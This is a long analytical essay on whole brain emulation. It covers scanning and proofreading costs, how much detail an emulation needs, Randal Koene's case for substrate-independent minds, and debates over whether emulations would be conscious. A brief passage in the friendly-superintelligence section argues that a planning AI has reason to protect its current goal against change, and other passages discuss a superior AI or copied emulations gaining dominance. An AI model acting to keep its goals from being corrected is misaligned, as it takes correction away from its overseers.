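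Imaging speed is a bigger problem. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that within ten years an electron microscope would scan with 1,000 beams at once, each recording a million voxels a second. They also expected that only a tenth of the brain would need the finest resolution, because software can follow thick bundles of fibres in coarser images. With 1,000 such microscopes, the job would take:

$$\frac{1.1\times10^{20}\text{ voxels}}{1{,}000\times10^{9}\text{ voxels per second}}=1.1\times10^{8}\text{ seconds}\approx3.5\text{ years}$$

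The best electron microscopes now have 91 beams and can record up to 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but sample changes and breakdowns reduce the average to 100 to 200 million. Zanichelli and colleagues report that imaging a whole human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. That is roughly 300,000 machine-years, compared with 3,500 in the roadmap. The new estimate is higher because it covers the whole brain at full resolution and because the microscopes are five to ten times slower than Sandberg and Bostrom had hoped. At $500,000 to $10 million each, the microscopes alone would cost between $15 billion and $300 billion.

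Expansion microscopy, a cheaper method, may replace electron microscopes. Researchers embed tissue in a gel that swells, moving the tissue's parts far enough apart for a light microscope to resolve synapses. The method can also show selected proteins, which electron microscopes mostly miss. In one demonstration, a fairly inexpensive microscope recorded about 17 million voxels a second. Nobody has tried the method on anything close to the scale of a human brain, and large samples can distort as they swell.

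So far, the largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. It came from a patient having surgery for epilepsy.

### Tracing the neurons

Proofreaders correct the tracing software's mistakes by rejoining neurons it has split and separating neurons it has merged. A fibre one millimetre long can pass through 50,000 images, so even rare errors add up. In the human sample, proofreaders spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron, and only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in the first release had been proofread.

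Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the full cost of reconstructing a neuron, from preparing the tissue to proofreading. After adjusting for inflation, it fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost:

$$86\times10^{9}\times\$100=\$8.6\text{ trillion}$$

The true figure could be several times higher or lower, because neurons vary so much in size and shape. Proofreading only the nearby branches of one large neuron from a mouse's cortex takes about 40 hours, which costs $400 at $10 an hour. At that rate, proofreading a human brain would cost $34 trillion. But these neurons are among the hardest to trace. About 69 billion of a person's neurons are in the cerebellum, which makes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, so most human neurons occupy far less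 tissue than a typical cortical cell. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite an estimate of more than $1 billion for proofreading a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. That is at least $14 per neuron, and at that rate a human brain would cost at least $1.2 trillion.

These figures use recent prices, and prices are falling. PATHFINDER, an AI system for tracing neurons, increased proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. The total cost per neuron has fallen by a factor of 165 in about 40 years. Another fall of that size would reduce the $8.6 trillion to about $52 billion.

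The price of a scan matters more for Koene's aim than for Hanson's forecast. Hanson's economy needs at most about a thousand scans, and the owners can spread the cost of each over a huge number of copies. Someone who wants to outlive their brain has to pay for a scan of it.

### How much detail is enough

The largest unknown is how much detail an emulation needs. Moving from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the computing requirement by ten million and changes what the scan has to measure. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants favoured levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might work, and two thought the first emulations might need details from levels 8 or 9. Fiala expected level 4 to be the minimum for capturing an individual, but thought a model would probably need at least level 6 to reproduce everything neurons compute.

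People who think a connectome is nearly enough can point to evidence that function can be inferred from structure. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study of mouse cortex in which the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. If that holds across the brain, researchers could estimate synapse strengths from electron microscope images. The chemistry of learning may also be simpler than it looks. About 200 kinds of molecule help change synapses, but Sandberg and Bostrom note that many may be redundant ways of doing a few basic jobs. If so, a model could replace them with a short rule for when a synapse strengthens or weakens.

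However, some important differences are invisible in electron microscope images. Silent synapses, for example, look just like active ones but lack working receptors of the kind that normally respond to a signal. A model that treated them as active would contain connections that the living brain was not using. Stains for particular proteins can reveal the difference, but current methods show only about 20 proteins in the same tissue.

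Neuromodulators are a further difficulty because they change how whole groups of neurons respond, affecting mood, learning and perception. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200, along with about ten major transmitters, and expected researchers to find more. Many neuromodulators spread through the fluid between cells, so a wiring diagram does not show which neurons they reach, and some linger long after their release. The same circuit can behave differently depending on the chemicals around it.

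Glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells, may also take part in its computations. They send slow waves of calcium to one another and can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it possible but unlikely that an emulation would need to include them. Including them would increase the storage requirement at least tenfold. The computing requirement would grow less, because glial signals take seconds and the model could update them less often.

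A scan doesn't have to measure everything an emulation must contain. If a chemical process works the same way in everyone, researchers can study it in other brains and add it to every emulation as a general rule. Only features that differ from person to person have to come from the scan. So even if neuromodulators are essential to an emulation, scanning the brain with an electron microscope could still work, as long as the images show which cells release and detect them. The problem is much more serious if a person's memories depend on molecular states that can't be seen in the shape of a synapse.

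Sandberg and Bostrom describe experiments in which quite different combinations of ion channels gave a model neuron the same firing pattern. This suggests that an emulation doesn't have to match every channel exactly. But the combinations that worked were relatively isolated from one another, so a mixture of two could fail, and averages won't necessarily fill gaps in the data.

Zanichelli and colleagues think that how much detail an emulation needs is an empirical question. They propose studying small animals, where researchers can record brain activity, map the connections and measure the molecules in the same individual, then find out which details a model can leave out.

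### Preserving a brain for later

Someone who dies before brain scanning is possible could still become an emulation if the preserved brain keeps the right information. The two main ways to preserve a brain are to fix the tissue with chemicals and to store it at very low temperatures. Once the tissue is stable, scanning can wait. Kenneth Hayworth, another workshop participant, proposed keeping a sliced brain as a physical library, so that researchers could return to the same slices with new stains or better microscopes. This would not work with methods that destroy each layer after imaging it.

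Preservation stops all electrical activity, so anything the brain holds only as a pattern of firing is lost. Sandberg and Bostrom expected this to erase memories of the time just before the scan but little else. They pointed to people who nearly drowned in cold water and recovered with their personalities intact after their brain activity had stopped for a while. These cases are good evidence that long-term memory does not depend on continuous firing, but weaker evidence that preservation works, because those patients kept the chemistry of a living brain, some of which fixation or freezing may destroy.

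## Koene's case for substrate-independent minds, 2000 to 2013

The 2008 roadmap describes how someone might emulate a brain, but doesn't give reasons for doing so. Koene argues that people need substrate-independent minds to last in a changing universe and keep up with AI. He began building a network of researchers in 2000. In his chapter for More and Vita-More, he recalled that he often had to present the idea to leading neuroscientists as if it were a conventional research interest. In May 2010, he and Suzanne Gildert founded Carboncopies, a non-profit that supports work on substrate-independent minds without favouring one method.

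He gave his reasons in several pieces between 2011 and 2013. Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), published the fullest version, a chapter called "Embracing Competitive Balance". Its main argument has six steps, though Koene doesn't number them:

1. Selection operates everywhere and at every scale.
2. In the long run, minds that can deliberately adapt to many environments will occupy most of the space and time that any intelligence influences.
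3. To be that adaptable, a mind must be able to change substrate.
4. People care more about the survival of their patterns of mind than about the survival of their genes.
5. Evolution fitted the human brain to spread genes in one environment, which doesn't make it good at preserving those patterns elsewhere.
6. People should therefore try to make their minds substrate-independent.

A separate argument about AI explains why Koene thinks they should hurry.

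### Selection and adaptability

33rd Square's *Randal Koene On Universal Darwinism and Pattern Survival* (2012) explains that universal Darwinism extends Darwin's mechanisms of variation, selection and heredity beyond biology. Koene uses the term more loosely. If a small, dense asteroid hits a large, porous one, the dense one is more likely to stay intact, and he counts that as selection. But asteroids don't have offspring that resemble them, so no adaptation builds up, and the example shows only that some things last longer than others. That may be enough for the next step in his argument, which requires only that minds unable to cope with new conditions die out or lose influence.

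Koene calls the next step the Cosmic Dominance Theorem, although his proof is informal. He imagines many kinds of intelligence, each suited to its own environment. As their environments change again and again, some kinds die out each time. Random mutation might eventually produce a mind that copes with nearly everything, but a mind that can deliberately redesign itself should become that adaptable much sooner.

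He gives no figures, but invented ones show how strong this effect could be. Suppose a specialised mind has a 90% chance of surviving each new environment and an adaptable one has a 99% chance. After 50 environments, the proportions still alive are:

$$0.90^{50}\approx0.5\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.99^{50}\approx60.5\%$$

This calculation ignores the danger of self-modification. In his 2011 abstract, Koene warned that human intelligence may be so finely balanced that most changes to it could threaten survival. He was drawing on Gildert's argument that a mind that can rewrite its own rewards may notice that no goal has any ultimate justification, and then stop acting, kill itself or lose out to minds with stronger drives. In the example above, if each redesign has more than about a 9% chance of destroying the mind, the adaptable minds do worse than the specialised ones.

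Koene replies that the most influential intelligences in the end will still be adaptable ones, however many others fail along the way. He may be right about that, but a person deciding whether to modify their own mind needs to know the chance of failure, which the theorem doesn't estimate.

He does little more than assert the step from adaptability to changing substrate. His best example, from 2013, is space travel. Instead of sending hardy bacteria to make another planet habitable, people could run their minds on hardware that already suits the planet. On Earth, though, humans have adapted to very different conditions with much the same brains, including, as Koene himself mentions, the move to crowded cities. According to *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, humans dominate other species through intelligence, "in particular collective intelligence". A society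 can adapt by sharing tools and knowledge even if its members' brains hardly change.

Even if selection favours substrate-independent minds, it doesn't follow that anyone should want one. Koene rejects a universal purpose and calls reason a tool for getting from A to B. He thinks goals come from evolved drives and acquired tastes. His forecast about cosmic dominance can therefore only motivate people who already want their patterns to last for a very long time, and they can't tell from it which patterns will last. In Moravec's scenario, competition leads uploaded people to replace their mental processes until they are no longer human.

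In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) makes the more modest claim that people will probably have to give up their biological core entirely if they are to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems. His argument depends on people wanting to keep up with machines, but it doesn't require a theory of selection across the cosmos.

### Patterns of mind and genes

Koene bases his account of what people value on ordinary perception. When someone holds a rock, nerves in the skin and eyes send signals to the brain, and the brain's processing of those signals produces the experience. He concludes that being alive, as a person experiences it, consists entirely of such processing. In his view, wanting to stay alive means wanting future experiences, processed in one's own way. He thinks personal identity lies more in this way of acquiring, representing and using experience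 than in the memory of particular events.

Genes built the brain, but Koene argues that people now care about other things. They celebrate thinkers, artists and leaders. Even when they admire a famous old family, they are interested in its social importance, not its DNA.

These examples show that people value ideas and achievements, which can survive without anyone's brain. 33rd Square quotes Koene's definition of a pattern as "some specific packet of information" that has certain effects when used. A book fits that definition. An author can spread her ideas by publishing them, but to go on having experiences she would need much more, including an emulation that is conscious and is still her. Koene's argument depends on people wanting to go on having experiences, but his examples mostly illustrate the wish to spread ideas.

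The choice between patterns and genes also leaves out people's concern for one another. Koene notes that humans care about their own lives, their children, their relatives, all humans and all living things, often in that order. A parent who loves an adopted child isn't trying to preserve the parent's own genes or pattern of mind.

Koene also argues that curing bodily ageing would not be enough, because experience changes even a healthy brain. A child's brain is highly connected and adapts easily. Activity then strengthens some connections and prunes others, so an older brain has stable pathways but is less flexible. Someone who lived to 200 might be fit and wise but find it hard to contribute new ideas. Koene therefore wants to augment minds as well as preserve them.

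Koene expected emulation to be easier than curing ageing, which he compared to keeping an old car running forever. He saw emulation largely as a problem of "data acquisition", and thought researchers could test their methods on a few cultured neurons before scaling up. He admitted that neither project was demonstrably easier. Collecting the data could itself be a very large task, given the estimate of 30,000 electron microscopes working for a decade.

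Koene wants to improve minds as well as preserve them, and these aims can conflict. If a person's identity lies in a characteristic way of handling experience, faster learning or different rewards could change what the emulation was supposed to save. Koene therefore proposes caution. Because an emulation gives full access to its own operations, its owner could try a small change briefly, compare the results with those of the original functions, and undo the change if necessary.

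That would catch sudden damage, but it is less useful against gradual change. After each modification, a slightly different mind decides whether to keep the result, and a mind with altered rewards may approve changes that the original would have rejected. Many small changes, each approved in this way, could produce a mind that the original person would never have chosen to become. Koene could reply that people also change greatly between childhood and old age without ceasing to exist. Whether that kind of continuity is enough for survival depends on the theory of identity one accepts, but relying on it means giving up the idea of a fixed pattern that competes and wins.

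### Can a mind that learns keep a fixed goal?

Koene considers building a "friendly" superintelligence to look after people, as an alternative to enhancing them. Its designers would give it a utility function $U(x)$, which scores each possible outcome $x$, and would choose the function so that the machine always acted in humanity's interests.

Koene argues that this plan contradicts itself, and he calls a mind that is adaptable but has a truly fixed goal "an oxymoron". People build AI because they want machines that learn. If designers restrict a guardian's ability to change, it will eventually meet a problem it can't solve, and living under its care would be like drifting on a prison ship. If they let it change freely, they can't guarantee that it will stay friendly. New information, programming errors or cosmic rays that flip bits in its memory could alter its goals. Even a slight change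 can matter over time, just as a small push can make a distant asteroid miss the Earth.

That claim is too strong. A chess program can learn new strategies for years while still trying only to win at chess, because learning doesn't change the definition of winning. An AI that plans ahead also has a reason to protect its present goal, since changing it will usually lead to a future that is worse by the AI's current standards. Engineers can also guard against flipped bits with backups and redundant hardware, which Koene himself counts among the advantages of substrate-independent minds.

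His practical objections are better. He points out that nobody had shown how to build such a system, that nobody knew which utility function would produce a future people would want, and that large programs always seem to contain bugs. A more intelligent system may also reinterpret a goal as it learns more about the world. A goal such as looking after humanity has no precise definition, unlike winning at chess.

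Koene's doubts about stable goals apply equally to enhanced humans. Emulated people would learn, make mistakes and deliberately edit their own rewards, so nobody could guarantee that they would stay friendly to anyone else. Koene gives two reasons to worry about them less. Early emulations would behave in familiar ways because they would have human minds, and the human brain did not evolve to improve itself by building its own successors. Both reasons become weaker as the emulations modify themselves.

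For Koene, the larger difference is that people could take part. He sees enhanced minds as humanity's own future, whereas a superior AI would leave humans under a "glass ceiling", unable to share in later discoveries. Taking part is attractive for people who upload, but on Koene's own reasoning, enhanced emulations could be as dangerous as AI to everyone else. He maintains that no lesser intelligence can count on safety alongside a far superior one, and he accepts that people who remain biological would be choosing to be less competitive.

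### A balance among many minds

Koene also doubted that the world could cooperate to build a safe superintelligence. Every group working on AI would have to accept oversight and halt or change its projects, and in 2012 nobody was trying to stop unconstrained projects. The promise of exceptional rewards might tempt a few people to break any agreement. He preferred to rely on the existing arrangement, in which billions of people have roughly similar abilities and no one can dominate all the others without provoking a rapid response.

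He called this the Red Queen's Hypothesis of Balance of Intelligence, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running just to stay in the same place. In a world with enough adaptive minds of similar intelligence, each improvement by one leads the others to compete, copy or cooperate, so the leaders stay only slightly ahead. Koene recommended emulation as a way for humans to remain among these minds.

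Human history is weaker evidence for such a balance than he suggests. People differ in wealth and power, but nobody can make a million adult copies of themselves in an afternoon. Emulated people could. A person with a million copies, each running at 1,000 times human speed, could do as many hours of thinking as a billion people in the same time:

$$10^{6}\text{ copies}\times10^{3}=10^{9}$$

If the copies shared the same aims, they could act as a single bloc. Power would then depend on who owned the hardware, and a few owners might pull far ahead before anyone else could respond.

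Koene is aware of part of this problem. He cites Sandberg's point that cheap copying of mental capital could make an AI economy grow extremely quickly, and he acknowledges that emulations would also benefit from copying, faster processors and larger memories. He hopes that limited resources would slow the leaders and that a large enough pool of competitors would catch up, but he doesn't estimate how quickly the leaders could grow or how many competitors would be enough. He also accepts that periods of balance must alternate with abrupt change. A brief imbalance could be enough for one group to take control permanently, particularly if it used that time to stop others from copying themselves.

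A balance of power among the strongest doesn't protect the weak, either. Other animals have gained little from rivalry among humans. Koene writes that the present balance serves the dominant species, and he takes this as a reason for people to stay among the dominant minds. To do that, people would need affordable access to emulation at about the same time, which would require some of the cooperation he considers unrealistic for AI.

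### Why he thought a late start could be too late

Koene fears AI arriving first because he thinks a superior AI would leave humans with little influence over events. He compares people who hope to use such an AI for their own purposes to laboratory mice that consider the experimenter a useful tool.

This is also why he opposed waiting for AI to solve the technical problems of emulation. In 2012 nobody knew how to build an AI with superhuman intelligence, so waiting for one would add another unsolved problem. Such an AI might not do what humans asked, and forcing it to obey could be as wrong as forcing a person. The emulation projects already seemed manageable to him. He thought researchers with enough money could complete them within a few decades, during the lifetimes of most people then alive.

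Koene argued that supporters of emulation can fund more research but can't control every AI laboratory. He concluded that there might be little to lose by speeding up emulation.

Koene gives no strong reason to think that the extra effort would make emulation arrive before AI. He had a clearer list of steps for emulation than for AI, but a project with a clear list can still take longer than one without, and capable AI did arrive first. Speeding up emulation research could also have significant drawbacks. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers will understand parts of the brain's workings long before they can emulate a brain, and that AI developers will use whatever proves powerful. If so, money meant to help emulation could help AI more.

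### Routes to a new substrate

Koene does not list his six routes to a substrate-independent mind in the 2011 abstract, the 2012 chapter or the 2013 one. But the neural engineer Bamford (2012), in *A Framework for Approaches to Transfer of a Mind's Substrate*, gives an idea of the range by sorting proposals into four kinds:

| | Built from the brain's parts | Built from the person's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
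| After collecting the data | Scan a brain and reconstruct it | Adjust a general human-like machine to match recordings of the person |
| While the person is alive | Replace the nervous system piece by piece | Let a human-like robot learn beside the person, perhaps with linked rewards and an overlapping body |

Whole brain emulation is a scanning method, and Koene considers it the most conservative route. He compares it to copying a painting speck by speck. With a much better theory of the mind, engineers could instead extract a person's mental functions and rewrite them to run efficiently on new hardware. Koene calls this "compilation", after the way a compiler turns a program into fast code for a particular machine. He thought nobody knew enough to attempt it.

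Koene wanted researchers to collect data on both structure and function because each has gaps that the other can help fill. A scan of structure alone may not show how each neuron behaves. Without a record of what the circuit did, researchers would also find it hard to verify their corrections to tracing errors.

The alternative is to treat each neuron as a black box, record its input and output signals, and find a rule that predicts the output from the input. Recording many neurons at once then suggests which ones affect which. But a recording captures only what happened while it was running, and a neuron might respond differently in situations that never came up. Researchers could stimulate the brain to reveal more responses, but the brain learns, so enough stimulation would change the connections they were trying to measure. A structural scan can reveal some of the possible responses that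 a recording misses.

In the More and Vita-More collection, Koene also recommended "successive partial transformations", with a check at every stage, instead of building an entire emulation before testing any of it. A mistake is much easier to find in one small circuit than among billions of neurons.

Bamford describes an experiment on rats that shows how such a check might work. In 2011 Theodore Berger and colleagues recorded signals in one part of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, passed the signals through an electronic model, and used the output to stimulate the next part. With the system switched on, a rat could perform a memory task even after the researchers had chemically blocked the natural pathway. They had fitted the model to the pathway's normal inputs and outputs, so they could compare the model with the pathway while both were working. But they did not report trying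 one animal's settings in another, so it remained unclear whether the model had captured anything specific to an individual.

Extending this method to a whole brain would be very difficult. Replacing smaller pieces gives surgeons more chances to correct mistakes, but it also means more operations, each with its own risks. Surgeons would also have to join living tissue to artificial parts at many more points, because the brain has far more connections inside it than at its edges. Inserting the electrodes would damage the tissue. Bamford judged the complete replacement of a nervous system infeasible with known technology. Gradual testing is therefore more useful as a guide to developing models than as a plan for surgery.

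### Rubin, Bray and Koene's reply

In a commentary that follows Koene's chapter in the Eden and colleagues collection, the cognitive scientist Philip Rubin admired the enthusiasm of writers on brain emulation but complained of "hubris" and too little attention to complexity. He asked how one would emulate something as simple as a chair. A person sits on a chair, a mouse may shelter under it from the rain, and an elephant might step on it and crush it. Whether a copy is good depends on what the object does for whoever uses it.

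Rubin thought the same was true of brains, whose functions extend "from neuron to neighborhood". He wanted researchers to consider meaning, culture, the body and how an animal interacts with its surroundings, not just neurons at one extreme and consciousness at the other.

Koene did not reply in the book, but his method partly answers Rubin's objection. A faithful copy of a brain should include whatever in that brain supports meaning or culture, even if nobody can explain how. The objection is stronger when researchers have to decide what to record and how to tell whether the copy works. A brain scan also leaves out the body, other people and the surrounding culture, so someone has to supply these separately. Koene has since worked on how to judge a copy. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose using functional tests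 to help choose which details to keep.

The Cambridge biologist Dennis Bray made a more detailed objection in another chapter of the same collection. He recalled a talk at the 2010 Singularity Summit in which the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski argued that reverse engineering the brain was within reach. A man with the motor neuron disease ALS asked why his illness was still incurable if scientists understood motor neurons so well, a question Bray considered fair.

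A single synapse contains hundreds of kinds of protein, and Bray argued that computer models leave out most of what goes on there. He described a 2009 IBM simulation with a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, roughly as many as a cat's brain has. It produced waves of activity but could not smell food or tell day from night. A real brain gets its abilities from years of development in a body, and its connections keep changing throughout life.

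In his printed reply, Koene said that repairing a system can be harder than replacing it. Engineers can design an integrated circuit, but they don't usually mend a broken one. Being unable to cure a disease therefore doesn't show that emulation is impossible. He also distinguished copying one brain's functions from understanding brains well enough to design new ones, and thought Bray's arguments concerned the second. The IBM simulation was not a copy of any individual cat. An emulation would start with circuits already shaped by development and learning, so it would not have to repeat that process.

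Koene did not want to model every molecule. He suggested that if a molecule such as microRNA switches many neurons from one mode to another, a single bit might be enough to represent the switch. He argued that capturing the correct relationship between every neuron's inputs and outputs would capture everything the neurons are responsible for, including a person's humour and sense of dignity.

The reply answers Bray's point about disease and most of his point about development, but it is less convincing about detail. A single bit can represent a molecule's state only if the molecule has two relevant states and researchers have found both, and Koene explains in his chapter why recordings can miss some of a neuron's responses. The emulation would also need accurate rules for how its connections change, or it would soon no longer learn the way the original did. Koene's claim about dignity assumes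 functionalism.

### Koene's later position

Koene (2014), in the slides *Advances toward substrate-independent minds*, kept the evolutionary theme and described the goal as "a most Adaptable Species". His abstract for a January 2025 workshop in Stockholm makes a medical case instead. Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, discusses devices ranging from small neural prostheses to a whole-brain prosthesis, and does not mention cosmic selection or a race with AI.

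He now thinks the main technical challenge is to turn a connectome into a working model. How much detail this takes depends on what the emulation is for. For medical use, he requires the emulation to preserve the patient's cognitive abilities and subjective sense of self. He also says more openly that he assumes scale separation holds at some suitable level of detail and that a chain of psychological causes can continue from the brain to its replacement. He notes that these assumptions broadly fit functionalism.

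The medical case avoids the weakest parts of the evolutionary one, because a patient with a failing brain has a reason to want a replacement regardless of what selection favours in the very long run. But it raises an ethical problem that the 2012 chapter does not discuss. Researchers would probably build several imperfect emulations of a patient before they had a good one, and Koene asks whether it would be acceptable to discard the imperfect ones.

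## Whether an emulation would be conscious, from 2010 on

Koene's question about discarding imperfect emulations matters most if an emulation can feel something. Chalmers examined whether it can in a 2010 paper and republished the part about uploading in 2014. He calls a being conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. He pointed out that nobody has a "consciousness meter", and that we might know everything about an emulation's structure and still not know whether it is conscious.

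### Functions, programs and detail

The case for conscious emulations combines three claims that people often treat as one. One is functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do, so pain is whatever state results from injury and makes an animal cry out, protect the wound and avoid the same danger later.

Computationalism adds that the relevant activity is computation, so running the right program is enough for consciousness. In *On biological and artificial consciousness*, Milinkovic and Aru describe the combined view as a commitment to the right information processing, typically at some privileged scale. A functionalist can reject computationalism. For example, if the things a neuron does that matter for consciousness include releasing chemicals, a program that represents those chemicals would not be enough, because it doesn't release any.

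The remaining claim is that a particular emulation is detailed enough to preserve the functions that matter. Scale separation matters here as well as for behaviour. According to the essay *Is the mind a program?*, the risk that consciousness depends on something missing from a description of the brain grows with how much the description leaves out and how strongly the omitted details affect the rest. Experiments can't directly show that a model includes everything needed for experience, as they can for behaviour.

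Some people try to settle whether an emulation would be conscious by appealing to the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a simple idealised computer, the Turing machine, can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. Pigliucci (2013), a philosopher at the City University of New York, objected that the thesis does not prove computationalism, because it is about calculation, not experience. Even if a computer could calculate everything a brain will do, that would show only that it could predict the brain's behaviour.

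### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers starts by assuming a perfect emulation, in which every neuron, and any other part of the brain that matters, has a counterpart in the computer that turns the same inputs into the same outputs. He calls such a copy a functional isomorph. No program can be a functional isomorph if some of what neurons do is impossible to compute, but Chalmers sets that possibility aside to ask whether the copy would be conscious.

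He then imagines making the copy gradually. A tiny device attaches to a neuron, learns to reproduce its behaviour and takes its place, and the process repeats until no biological neurons remain. According to Pober and Schwitzgebel's *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2026), Tom Cuda published an argument of this kind in 1985 and Chalmers presented his own in 1996. The procedure resembles the operation in Moravec's *Mind Children*, but Chalmers uses it to argue that the patient's experience would survive.

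Each device does just what the neuron it replaces did, so the patient behaves normally throughout and says that nothing has changed. The patient's experience could vanish suddenly, fade or persist.

If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing one of the brain's 86 billion neurons would make the difference between full experience and none. Surgeons could replace that neuron in ten smaller steps, and the same question would arise about each step. Either the loss is gradual, or one tiny change ends a rich mental life without affecting anything the brain does. Chalmers considers the second possibility extremely unlikely.

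If experience faded, colours might turn grey, or the patient might lose all visual experience but still hear. The patient would go on admiring the reds of a sunset, probably sincerely, since the processes that produce beliefs would work as before. Such a person would be conscious and rational but badly wrong about their own present experience. Chalmers finds this implausible too. He concludes that full experience most likely persists, and that a complete emulation, the last stage of the process, would be conscious.

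He supports this by pointing out that nobody knows how neurons produce experience or how silicon could, and he sees no difference between the two that would explain why only neurons can.

The weakest step in Chalmers's argument is the rejection of fading. The patient's reassuring reports aren't evidence against fading, because the devices would produce the same words whatever happened to the patient's experience. Pober and Schwitzgebel also think it reasonable to doubt what a half-replaced patient says. The argument therefore depends on how strange it would be for a clear-thinking person to be so wrong about their own experience. Someone already convinced that silicon can't support experience may accept that a person could be that wrong.

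Chalmers expected that people would stop doubting that consciousness survives the process once they had friends and relatives with partly replaced brains who behaved normally. That is a plausible forecast of public opinion, but normal behavior would make people just as confident if their friends' experience were fading.

### Whether a chip could replace a neuron

The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Ned Block reject an earlier step in the argument, the claim that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Pober and Schwitzgebel find this convincing and list some of the difficulties. Small differences in the length of a nerve fibre change when its signals arrive. A neuron's membrane has tens of thousands of ion channels, which respond differently to different chemicals. Nitric oxide passes straight through membranes and acts on structures inside the cell. Blood flow and glia also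 affect neurons, and many changes build up inside a cell without immediately causing it to fire. A replacement that handled all of this correctly would probably have to be another biological neuron.

The argument may not need exact replacement. A commenter on the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's *How to resist the fading qualia argument* noted that brains are noisy and differ widely from one another. An artificial neuron might then be good enough if its errors never push the brain into a state that no conscious brain would be in. This resembles the softer standard that Sandberg and Bostrom set for emulations, but a chip that ignored nitric oxide could fail even that standard.

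The objection is also stronger against the gradual procedure than against emulation itself. Halfway through the procedure, a chip is surrounded by living neurons and must release real nitric oxide to affect them. In a finished emulation, all the neurons are software, so modelled nitric oxide can act on modelled cells. The critics may therefore be right that nobody could carry out the swap. Chalmers would then lose his main argument, but that wouldn't show that a scanned and emulated brain lacks experience.

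### Simulated storms

The philosopher John Searle's objection, which Blackford explains in his introduction to *Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014), applies even to a perfect emulation. Searle holds that "mental states are biological phenomena", like digestion. In Blackford's example, a computer model of a tornado can be accurate in every detail but will never damage a house, because the damage comes from moving air. Searle also argues that a computer manipulates symbols, which are about something only because people interpret them.

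Searle had applied this reasoning to brain emulation in 1980. He considered a program that reproduces the neuron firings of a Chinese speaker. He then imagined a man who knows no Chinese running the same process by opening and closing valves in a huge system of water pipes, and argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. A functionalist can answer that the whole system understands Chinese, and that a single neuron seems no more able to understand it than a single pipe.

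Chalmers agrees with Searle that a simulated rainstorm is not wet. But he adds that a simulated computer really is a computer, because being a computer depends only on how a system's parts affect one another. He calls such a property an organisational invariant. Similarly, a chess program really plays chess. The rainstorm example shows that simulating a process doesn't always produce it, but it doesn't show whether consciousness is more like wetness or playing chess. Chalmers thinks the replacement argument shows that consciousness is an organisational invariant, so his answer to Searle depends on whether that argument works.

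Pigliucci replied to Chalmers in another chapter of *Intelligence Unbound*. The philosopher John Danaher assessed the reply for IEET, a technology think tank. He wrote that Pigliucci appealed to Jerry Fodor, a founder of the computational theory of mind who later denied that it covers all mental processes. Danaher thought this was little more than an appeal to authority, and that Pigliucci's remarks about Turing machines missed broader kinds of computation, including analogue ones.

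Danaher was more impressed by Pigliucci's doubts about functional isomorphs. Neurons have to grow, form synapses, and release and respond to chemicals, and a radically different chemistry might not be able to do this. Whether silicon neurons would work is an empirical question that nobody has answered. Danaher compared the brain with the heart. Engineers can check an artificial heart because everything it needs to do is observable from outside, but some facts about consciousness cannot be observed that way.

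These points are good reasons for doubt, but they don't show that conscious emulations are impossible. Pigliucci's position is also less sweeping than the view Chalmers attributes to biological theorists, that nothing nonbiological can be conscious. As Blackford notes, Searle and Pigliucci allow that some other physical system might have a brain's causal powers. They deny that a digital computer can get those powers from processing information alone.

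*The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), from Google DeepMind, makes a similar argument. Voltages in a chip vary continuously, and they count as ones and zeros only because someone has decided which voltages stand for which. On this view, symbolic computation can't create consciousness, because it already requires a conscious being to define the symbols. A functionalist can reply that the chip's circuits would affect one another in the same way if nobody had labelled the voltages. That reply relies on the machine's physical organisation and gives up the idea that the abstract program is enough for consciousness.

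### One program on two machines

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, ties consciousness directly to physical organisation. Its measure, Φ (phi), is how far the parts of a system together determine the system's past and future states beyond what the parts do separately. A camera sensor with a million light detectors records a lot of information, but the detectors don't affect one another. Splitting the sensor in two doesn't change how either half works, so its Φ is zero.

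To calculate Φ, a researcher looks for the way of dividing the system that makes the least difference. The number of ways to split $n$ parts into two groups is $2^{n-1}-1$. For the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, that is already:

$$2^{301}-1\approx4\times10^{90}$$

Nobody can check that many divisions, so researchers have to approximate Φ or infer it from a system's design.

Integrated information theory treats physical causal structure as crucial, as the blog post *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* (2019) notes, so Φ is a property of the hardware running an emulation. An ordinary computer stores emulated neurons as numbers and updates them with the same circuits it would use for a spreadsheet. The numbers describe a densely connected brain, but the transistors are connected quite differently. Supporters of the theory therefore expect such a machine to have little or no consciousness,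 however well it behaves. Christof Koch, a prominent supporter, criticises uploading for assuming that copying the brain's organisation and computations would preserve experience, according to Last Minute Lecture's *The Future of Consciousness*. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, whom the 2019 blog post quotes, thinks no law of physics prevents uploading.

The same emulation could be conscious on other hardware. Engineers can build a neuromorphic computer in which each artificial neuron is a physical circuit, and connect the circuits as the brain's neurons were connected. If the wiring reproduces enough of the brain's causal structure, Φ could be high. An em might then gain or lose consciousness when its owner moved it to a data centre with different hardware, without any change in its work or in what it said about itself. Some ems in a clan of identical copies could be conscious and others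 not, and an employer who chose hardware by price would have no reason to notice the difference.

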